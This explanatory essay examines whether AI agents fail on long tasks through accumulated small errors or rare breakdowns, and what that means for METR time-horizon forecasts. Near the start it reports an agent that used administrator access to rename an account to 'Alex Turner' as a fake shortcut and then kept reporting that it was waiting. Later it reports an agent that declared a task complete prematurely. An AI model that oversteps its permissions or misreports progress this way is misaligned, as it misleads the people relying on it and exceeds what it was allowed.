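# How AI agents fail on long tasks: piled-up small errors or rare breakdowns, and what follows for forecasts from task length

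## The question and why forecasters care

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that the model can choose its next command. Agents write programs, search the web and fill in spreadsheets with little supervision, but they succeed less often as tasks get longer. One common explanation is that many small errors pile up until the work can't be saved. Another is that most of the work is sound, but a few large errors or a collapse into loops or inaction end the attempt. Which explanation is right affects both how much work a person can hand to an agent today and forecasts of when agents will do jobs that take people weeks or months.

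One failed attempt at an office task shows how hard it can be to tell piled-up small errors from a rare breakdown. The task comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a simulated software company with 175 tasks, internal websites, and colleagues played by a language model over the company chat. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces what one agent did. It had an administrator's login to the chat, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The attempt ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, with nothing copied and the account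 still under the wrong name.

Xu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same incident, but in their account the agent renamed another user. They say the agent could not find the right person to ask, so it took a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task.

This failure could count as one error or many. The renaming could be the single bad decision, with everything else its consequence. The misdirected message could also count separately, as could each of the 81 turns of waiting, since each was another chance to check. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory, but they attribute the damage to the way the steps connect. By their count, only two actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and both were among roughly the first 17.

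A run is one attempt by an agent at a task (many papers say trajectory). A step is one action and its result, such as a command and its output. The number of steps is a poor measure of how long a task is, because failures can add steps. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested took 27 steps per task on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, took 40 and succeeded about a third as often, because in some runs it got stuck in loops or wandered. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Testing whether longer tasks cause more failures therefore requires a measure of length that failures do not inflate.

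### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the right file from a list, take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.

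The last stage is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Fitting the curve gives its steepness, β, and the agent's 50% time horizon, h, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1, with natural logarithms. The agent then has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

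The formula assumes that difficulty for the agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 AI systems. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

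Length in this method always means how long a task takes a human, not how many steps an agent takes or how long it runs. METR explains on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

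A task's measured length also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. The Alex Turner task has no length in METR's sense, because Xu and colleagues did not time people on their tasks.

### The task-length argument

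Time horizons put very different models on one scale, which makes them attractive to forecasters. The task-length argument runs from the growth of these horizons to the conclusion that agents will soon do weeks or months of work. It needs four premises:

1. Time horizons have grown exponentially.
2. The growth will continue.
3. Once agents succeed half the time at tasks of a given length, reliable success at that length follows soon after.
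4. Real work resembles the test tasks closely enough for the results to carry over.

The growth so far has the best support. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Individual values are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. This raised the horizon estimates by 28 to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

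Measurements are sparse for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

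Forecasts from task length assume that growth will continue. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching it. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress think growth may slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the recent acceleration as a sign that artificial general intelligence is perhaps three years away, but predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Growth could also speed up. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that changing the assumption about how growth accelerates in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

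The reliability premise is harder to check. METR notes that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Its 80% horizons are several times shorter than its 50% horizons but have grown at a similar pace, and it expects a similar pattern at higher success rates. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. For demanding work, the premise therefore rests on extrapolation from the 50% and 80% horizons.

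Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which the original suite is unrealistic: a program scores every task, the environment mostly stays the same while the agent works, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. The last limitation matters for how agents fail, because a forgiving suite will show fewer irreparable errors than unforgiving work would. They also found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although success on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening.

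The pattern of failure matters most for the reliability premise. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considered the case where an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If horizons double every seven months, 99% success at a given task length would then arrive about four years after 50% success. The wait could differ under other patterns. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and never at others, users might get high reliability now by giving it only the first kind, provided they can identify them. If runs mostly fail by getting stuck, a monitor that restarts them might help before the model improves.

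How agents fail also bears, though less strongly, on the premise that growth in horizons will continue. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent gains a good deal when it stops repeating failed commands, but it can make that gain only once. Whether other gains of similar size remain depends on what still makes runs fail.

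### Size, timing and reversibility

Discussions of agent failure often confuse three questions: how large an error is, when in the run it occurs, and whether the agent can undo it. Two runs that Kwa and colleagues describe, both from a task of debugging a small amount of Python code, show that an error's size alone is a bad guide to whether the agent will recover. In one, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, which is easy to correct, but it gave up after many attempts to understand the resulting error. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger mistake. It put new code in the wrong place, then produced indentation errors and duplicated functions while trying to move it. It recovered by rewriting the whole file from scratch.

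A fatal error is one after which the run can no longer succeed, and it can be small and come at the end. Xu et al. describe another run at the simulated company, in which an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague named Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task complete without contacting her. It could easily have fixed the omission one step earlier, but not once it had ended the task. A recoverable error is one that the agent can still notice and undo, whether or not it ever does.

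A run fails by accumulation when several errors, each survivable alone, together exceed what the task tolerates. One of METR's eight-hour tasks asks for a financial backtesting program to run 30 times faster. If flawless work made it 40 times faster and each mediocre design choice cut the remaining speedup by a tenth, one such choice would leave the program 36 times faster and two would leave it about 32 times faster, both enough to pass. A third would reduce the speedup to about 29, and the run would fail even though none of the three choices was enough to fail it alone.

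This is narrower than what people often mean by compounding errors. The usual calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, which treats every step as an opportunity for an error that fails the whole task. Ord interprets METR's results this way. On his account, longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them is enough to fail the task.

A breakdown is a lasting change from coherent work to loops, false beliefs or inaction. The Alex Turner run fits this description best. Renaming the account went beyond what the task allowed, but nothing in Wang and colleagues' description suggests that it put the real Alex out of reach. The agent could apparently have searched the directory at any of those 81 turns. Two observations in the run showed evidence of its mistake, but it acted on neither. The failure is harder to diagnose because the bad decision came early and the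 failure became final only when the run stopped. Someone who read only the last 80 steps would see an idle agent and miss the decision that led to the idling, which came in the first 17.

Some runs fit none of these definitions because they fail from the start, meaning the agent could never do the task. One of the repairs to METR's own code required simple comments across ten Python files, which would take a maintainer less than five minutes, and models failed it in all of about 30 runs. Such tasks may be common near an agent's horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With only a handful of runs per task, failing every time does not prove that success was impossible. Still, much of that 50% reflects which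 task the agent received rather than what went wrong during the run.

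## What the probability models predict

A probability model of agent failure uses the chance of an error at each step to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. It can predict what success rates would look like if agents failed in a given way, but it can't establish how real agents fail. The best-known model comes from an argument about text generation, not agents. People usually cite it to describe small errors piling up, but in the model the first error makes the whole run fail.

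### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta at the time, made the argument in a talk at MIT in July 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, assumed that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

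P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that models of this type are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the redesign he proposed, a system would first search for a good answer in an abstract form and only then put it into words. LeCun (2024) showed the same slide at Harvard, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes him making the argument again in New York.

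The formula also applies to agents, with steps in place of tokens. Wang and colleagues use it as a baseline, in which an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a chance of a flawless run that drops below one half at 69 steps. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), for the formula to be exact, steps must fail independently with the same probability, and the final answer must be right only when every step is right.

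If a task requires every step to be right, small errors cannot accumulate, because the first one makes the run fail. In a typical failure at a 1% error rate, the agent completes dozens of steps correctly and then fails the task because of one mistake. Longer tasks are riskier because they give the agent more chances to make such a mistake.

Under LeCun's definition, e is the rate of errors that cannot be repaired, because a text leaves the set of correct answers only when no continuation could make it correct. If a model writes a wrong sum and fixes it a line later, the text has not left the set, provided that an answer with a visible correction counts as correct. So e may be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, and nobody can estimate it by counting those mistakes.

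Wang and colleagues also give a more general formula, which does not require errors to be independent or equally likely:

S_N = (1 − λ_1) · (1 − λ_2) · … · (1 − λ_N)

Here S_N is the probability that a run gets through N steps without a fatal failure, and λ_t is the hazard at step t, the chance of a fatal failure at that step given none before it. The equation holds for any pattern of failure, and LeCun's formula is the special case in which the hazard is the same at every step. The dispute is therefore over two empirical questions: whether the hazard stays constant, and how far it lies below the rate of ordinary errors.

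Most replies to LeCun accept the multiplication but question the assumptions behind it. LeCun conceded part of the point himself, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. He called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after a slip. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes testing empirically whether a model with recoverable errors fits trained systems better, especially systems in which a verifier checks the output. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects to the related claim that text becomes incoherent or false once it drifts away from anything in the training data, because text can be unlike the training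 data and still make sense.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen the horizon

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. Write p for the accuracy per step, so that p = 1 − e. The horizon H at success rate s is the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to s:

p^H = s

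Taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The 50% horizon is 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, 139 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. When accuracy is close to perfect, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. An extra half a percentage point of accuracy adds 70 steps to the horizon of an agent at 99% but less than half a step at 90%.

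Sinha and colleagues infer that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If an agent halves its error rate four times, starting from 1%, its accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to about 99.94%, which would look like stagnation on a chart of test scores. But its horizon grows sixteenfold, from 69 steps to about 1,100. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially while gains in single-step accuracy shrink, and Sinha and colleagues offer this as a way to read METR's trend.

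This conversion does not predict how fast horizons will grow. Each doubling requires the agent to halve its remaining errors, and the formula gives no reason to expect the next halving to be as easy as the last. The remaining errors may also differ in kind from those that earlier models stopped making.

The error rate per step also depends on what counts as a step. Dividing each step into ten lowers a 1% error rate to about 0.1% without changing the agent, the task or the predicted chance of success. A low error rate per step is therefore weak evidence that an agent's errors are minor.

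Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and state its assumptions, which they share with LeCun: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. Their experiments contradict the assumption about accuracy, which fell as tasks went on, partly because models make more errors when their context already contains their own errors, an effect called self-conditioning. They add that models may also correct their mistakes. Under the formula's assumptions, an agent can complete far fewer steps reliably than it can complete with a 50% chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps without an error and a 99% chance of completing one.

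### Three agents with the same 50% point

No accepted theory determines which model fits agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them. We can still work out how the candidate models differ, using three hypothetical agents that each succeed half the time on tasks of 100 steps.

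For the first-error agent, any error is fatal, and each step carries a 0.69% chance of one. This is LeCun's formula again. The fifth-error agent makes errors at a steady random rate of about 4.7 per 100 steps, but it survives four of them and fails only at the fifth, which makes it a simple case of accumulation. The falling-hazard agent is most at risk early in the task. Its survival curve has the Weibull form, a standard one in the study of how long machines and patients last:

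S(n) = 0.5^((n/100)^k)

The hazard falls as a task goes on if the shape parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, this agent's hazard falls from about 1% per step at step 10 to 0.4% at step 100.

| Task length | First error fatal | Fifth error fatal | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 93% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 50 steps | 71% | 91% | 63% |
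| 100 steps | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 25% | 4% | 35% |
| 400 steps | 6% | under 0.1% | 20% |

The fifth-error agent is the most reliable of the three on short tasks and by far the least reliable on long ones. It cannot fail in its first four steps because it has not had time to make five errors. Its hazard is 0.6% per step at step 50, then rises to 1.7% at step 100 and 2.9% at step 200, as more of the surviving runs have already made four errors.

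This drop becomes steeper as the task tolerates more errors, because chance matters less when many errors have to add up. If the fiftieth error is fatal, an agent with the same 50% point of 100 steps would make about 50 errors per 100 steps, and most runs of that length would contain between 43 and 57. Most runs would therefore fail close to step 100, and success would fall from about 93% at 80 steps to about 9% at 120. An agent that fails through true accumulation is dependable up to a certain length and rarely succeeds much beyond it. When a single error is fatal, success declines gradually because chance matters at every length.

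Even if success drops sharply at a certain length on each task, the results of a whole test suite may not show a sharp drop. Some tasks tolerate more errors than others, so the drops come at different lengths and average out to a gradual decline. Averaging can also make the hazard appear to fall when it is constant on every task, because the runs that last longer come disproportionately from the easier tasks. A falling hazard could also be real. For instance, if an agent has to understand an unfamiliar program before changing it, failure may be most likely in the early steps.

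A 50% horizon alone cannot distinguish the three agents, even though the fifth-error agent makes errors about seven times as often as the first-error agent. Horizon growth over time does not help much either, because halving the error rate doubles the horizon for both. Success rates on tasks much shorter or much longer than the 50% horizon do distinguish them. The shorter tasks are more useful in practice, since a long task that an agent almost always fails yields little information unless someone runs it many times.

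### Clustered errors

The effect of dropping the independence assumption from LeCun's formula depends on what else stays the same. Critics of the formula attack this assumption most often, and they usually assume that dropping it changes the forecast in only one direction.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, attempts tasks of 100 steps, and fails a task at its first error. If the errors are scattered at random, it succeeds in 37% of runs. If the same number of errors fall in only a fifth of the runs, at a rate of 5% per step, it succeeds in just over 80%. Four fifths of the runs have no errors by assumption, and a few of the others avoid them by luck. Success more than doubles at the same average error rate because most of the clustered errors fall in runs that have already failed, where they do no further harm.

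In practice, agents' errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after an incorrect one. In tasks where the agent operated a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty, because errors are more likely at every step of a hard task. The data do not show how much of the gap comes from one error causing the next.

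If the software engineering figures held throughout a 100-step run, the agent's long-term error rate would be about 4.8% per step, and just under 5% of runs would contain no error. If errors occurred at the same average rate but were scattered at random, only 0.7% of runs would be error-free. Clustering therefore makes error-free runs more than six times as common, although the agent would still rarely succeed if every error were fatal.

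Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) are more pessimistic in *Beyond pass@1*. They expect reliability to fall faster on long tasks because a confused agent tends to stay confused. This can also be right, if the confusion adds errors instead of rearranging a fixed number of them. For example, one agent might have a constant 3% error rate, and another a 3% rate after correct steps and a 40.4% rate after wrong ones. Both complete the same share of 100-step runs without an error, because their error rates differ only after a first error. The second agent's extra errors lower its success rate only on tasks that tolerate at least one error. If a task tolerates up to four, the first agent succeeds 82% of the time and the second 53%.

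*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether failures are independent. It gives agents segments of work that involve calls to software services, first one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments on average. If segments failed independently, it would have completed about 35% of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. The paper estimates pass rates separately for each model and each simulated environment, so differences between them did not create the gap. The gap suggests that an agent that handles the early segments of an environment tends to handle the later ones too, and this clustering raises the completion rate for long chains. On this account, length matters mainly because a longer chain is more likely to contain the one segment that breaks the run.

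*APIFlow-Bench* acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A chain's grade depends on the last segment and the earlier results that segment needs, so some intermediate failures that would count against an agent on a single segment don't count in a chain. Independent segments would also give 72.7% if each passed 98.4% of the time, so lenient grading could explain the whole gap if it excused about two thirds of the failures. The result is evidence against multiplying single-segment scores to predict success on long chains, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from clustering.

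### Recovery

The fifth-error agent tolerates errors but never repairs them, while Wang and colleagues describe a model in which repair is possible. At any step, a run is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error but the task is not yet lost, and failed if the task is permanently lost. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

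Their example gives a clean run a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step (q = 0.03) and a contaminated run, one with an unrepaired error, a 5% chance of failing (b = 0.05). If contaminated runs never recover (r = 0), about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.25), about 60% survive, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate. Even a 5% chance of recovery, equal to the chance of failure, raises survival to about 30%. These parameters are illustrative and do not come from data on agents.

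A short calculation explains the size of the effect. A contaminated run must eventually either recover or fail, and since the two have probabilities r and b at each step, it fails in a share b/(b + r) of cases. New contaminations arise at a rate of q per step while the run is clean. If contaminated spells are short compared with the clean stretches between them, the long-run hazard is roughly their product:

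hazard ≈ q · b / (b + r)

With r = 0.25 this comes to 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.5% per step. The exact value is slightly lower, about 0.46%, because a contaminated run cannot become contaminated again. Without recovery the approximation reduces to q, or 3%. Recovery at this rate therefore lowers the long-run failure rate as much as cutting the number of errors to a sixth. When r is zero, the approximation is poor over a small number of steps, because runs can stay contaminated for many steps before they fail.

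Recovery makes the survival curve flatter without changing its basic shape. With r = 0.25, the hazard settles at a constant value after the first few steps, so survival declines exponentially, as in LeCun's formula. An agent that makes an error on 3% of steps and repairs most of them would have almost the same success rates as an agent that makes an unrecoverable error on 0.46% of steps. This is a problem for the test that Miranda proposes, because success rates at different lengths cannot separate the two agents. A researcher would also have to count the errors within each run that did no lasting harm.

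In this model, an early mistake can also lead to a late failure. If an agent does not notice its errors, the recovery rate r is close to zero, and a run can stay contaminated for a long time while still looking healthy. Wang and colleagues interpret loops the same way, as a contaminated state that the agent rarely leaves. The Alex Turner run would have spent 81 turns in that state. Such a breakdown differs from an ordinary slip because r is lower after it. A single average recovery rate would hide this difference, for example in an agent that corrects nearly all its typing mistakes but almost none of its false beliefs.

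A run that survives to the last step also does not always succeed, because it may still contain an error. With no recovery, about a tenth of the runs in Wang and colleagues' example have avoided failure after 100 steps, but only about half of those are free of errors. If the agent submits its work with an error still in it, the error may become final. This happened to the agent that declared its task complete before it had contacted Chen Xinyi.

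### A few decisive tokens

The models so far treat steps as equally risky, apart from any change in hazard as the run goes on. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk in generated text lies in a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The remaining tokens follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, so the model rarely gets them wrong. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. With m for the number of key tokens in a text of n tokens, their two-rate model is

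P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^m · (1 − e_non)^(n − m)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on all others.

Concentrating the risk in a few key tokens does not by itself make long outputs safer. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tokens are key, each with a 5% chance of a fatal error, and that the others carry no risk. A 100-token text then has a 60% chance of being correct. Spreading the same risk evenly, at 0.5% per token, gives 61%. If key tokens remain a tenth of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, as in LeCun's formula.

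Arbuzov and colleagues are optimistic because they also assume that key tokens make up a smaller share of the text as it grows. They consider three ways this could happen. If m, the number of key tokens, grows with the square root of n, the success rate follows a stretched exponential, which is a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.5. If m grows with the logarithm of n, the success rate falls more slowly, as a power of length. If m stops growing, the success rate stops falling. A 60% success rate at 100 tokens would fall to 0.6% at 10,000 tokens with square-root growth, and to 36% if every tenfold increase in length added five key tokens. It would still be 60% if m had stopped at ten, and practically zero if key tokens remained a constant share of the text.

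The evidence that key tokens are a small share of the text is better than the evidence that this share shrinks as the text gets longer. The share could be 9% at every length, with m growing in proportion to n. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a system that compresses its context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, and they argue that m must therefore have an upper limit. But if the system keeps 1% of its context, the amount it keeps still grows with the context. A model may also need little stored text to answer a question but still face many critical choices when it writes a long answer.

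They describe their work as a synthesis, not a derivation. No one has measured m, e_key and e_non together on a single benchmark, so the three decay curves are conjectures, not fits to data. They also leave the link between tokens and agents' longer reasoning steps to future work. They argue that m has an upper limit because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. That is easier to believe of a book with one thesis than of a software project, where every new component requires its own design choices.

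## What success rates by task length show

The way an agent's success rate changes with task length should show whether its hazard rises, falls or stays constant. Several researchers have reanalysed METR's results to find out which. Most now think the hazard falls with task length, but they have learned much less than they first hoped about why runs fail.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

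Ord proposed in May 2025 that the hazard is constant. He drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He did not compare the fits formally, and he favoured the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, which he could check against METR's figures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

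Ord took the exponential shape of the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. But in the discussion of *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, which proposes an alternative, he called the exponential model a first-order approximation and expected other models to improve on it.

We cannot infer from the curve whether the agent usually recovers from errors, because Wang and colleagues' model gives a roughly exponential curve in both cases.

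Ord also noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

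Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k equals 1 when it is. He found that k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. For the strongest models k was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for humans it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly linked to capability. Hamilton concluded that agents do not get worse as errors accumulate, and that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. He warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, particularly for early models that fail almost immediately.

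Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The two men describe the size of k differently. Ord puts the models' values at around 0.6, and Hamilton's text gives the range of 0.6 to 0.9. Hamilton refitted the curves on 3 February, after METR released new data, and reported no real change in the findings. He added that the overall hazard of GPT-5 and Claude Opus now looked similar to that of humans, but that humans still had a lower k. Whether the models' k is nearer 0.6 or 0.9 matters for reliability. On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is

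h80 / h50 = 0.322^(1/k)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 17 minutes if k were 0.9, but only 9 minutes if k were 0.6.

The Weibull curve does not fit the data better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, and that the logistic fitted slightly better when all the models were analysed together. This is not evidence against a falling hazard, because METR's curve usually has one too. When its steepness β is 1, an agent with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), and the hazard at t is 1/(h + t). For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the hazard is close to 1 per hour on the shortest tasks, 0.5 at one hour and 0.2 at four hours. The hazard also falls throughout if β is below 1.

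The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and separate at the extremes. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Before considering the data, he finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that more than 10,000 tasks would be needed to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000.

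### METR's checks on the curve

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) compares about a dozen ways of fitting the success rates. METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the agent's results on the hidden family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent predicted best. The Weibull curve and a logistic curve with a separate steepness for each agent were slightly worse, and about equal to each other.

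This suggests that differences in shape between agents are mostly noise. It also agrees with Hamilton's finding that k does not depend on capability. As models improve, the curve seems to move towards longer tasks without becoming steeper or flatter.

In the web version of his essay, Ord argued that if the horizons at every success rate double together, the hazard must have halved at every task length, whatever the shape of the curve. That is true only if the hazard is constant. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, doubling every horizon lowers the hazard at each length by only about a third.

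METR's note also shows how strongly a few failures on easy tasks affect the fit. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had strictly improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

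This may help explain a result that puzzled Ord in February. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so he expected Hamilton's fit to give it a low k, like a human's, but its k was similar to that of other agents. Until March, METR's fitting procedure also contained a mistake that flattened every curve, lengthening strong models' 50% horizons and shortening their 80% horizons. Part of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may therefore have come from METR's method.

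Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task recorded as one hour may take three, so the success rate at each recorded length combines results from tasks of different true lengths. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

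With the Weibull curve, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raises its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The formula above gives a k of about 0.50 for the uncorrected horizons and 0.66 for the corrected ones. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, because adding a comparable amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon. Still, inaccurate task lengths probably account for some of the apparent fall in hazard.

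### Each point is a different task

Survival analysis normally follows the same patients or machines over time and records when each one dies or breaks. METR's data record only whether each run passed, and the success rates at one hour and eight hours come from different sets of tasks. A "hazard at three hours" therefore compares three-hour tasks with slightly longer ones, and doesn't directly measure failures in the third hour of a run. An agent that fails an eight-hour task might have gone wrong in the first five minutes. These data therefore can't show the pattern Hamilton describes, in which people who survive the first few minutes rarely fail afterwards.

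The same gap weakens Ord's original inference. Suppose some tasks contain a part that the agent can never do, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. Success could then fall exponentially with length across the test suite, even if the agent made no random errors and so got the same result every time it repeated a task. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a great deal.

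When there are few tasks, other differences between them can also overwhelm the effect of length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at two to four hours. The few tasks just above two hours were probably unusually hard for the model, since its ability is unlikely to disappear at that length.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can also make a constant hazard appear to fall substantially. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a hazard of 1.0 per hour.

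| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant hazard fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
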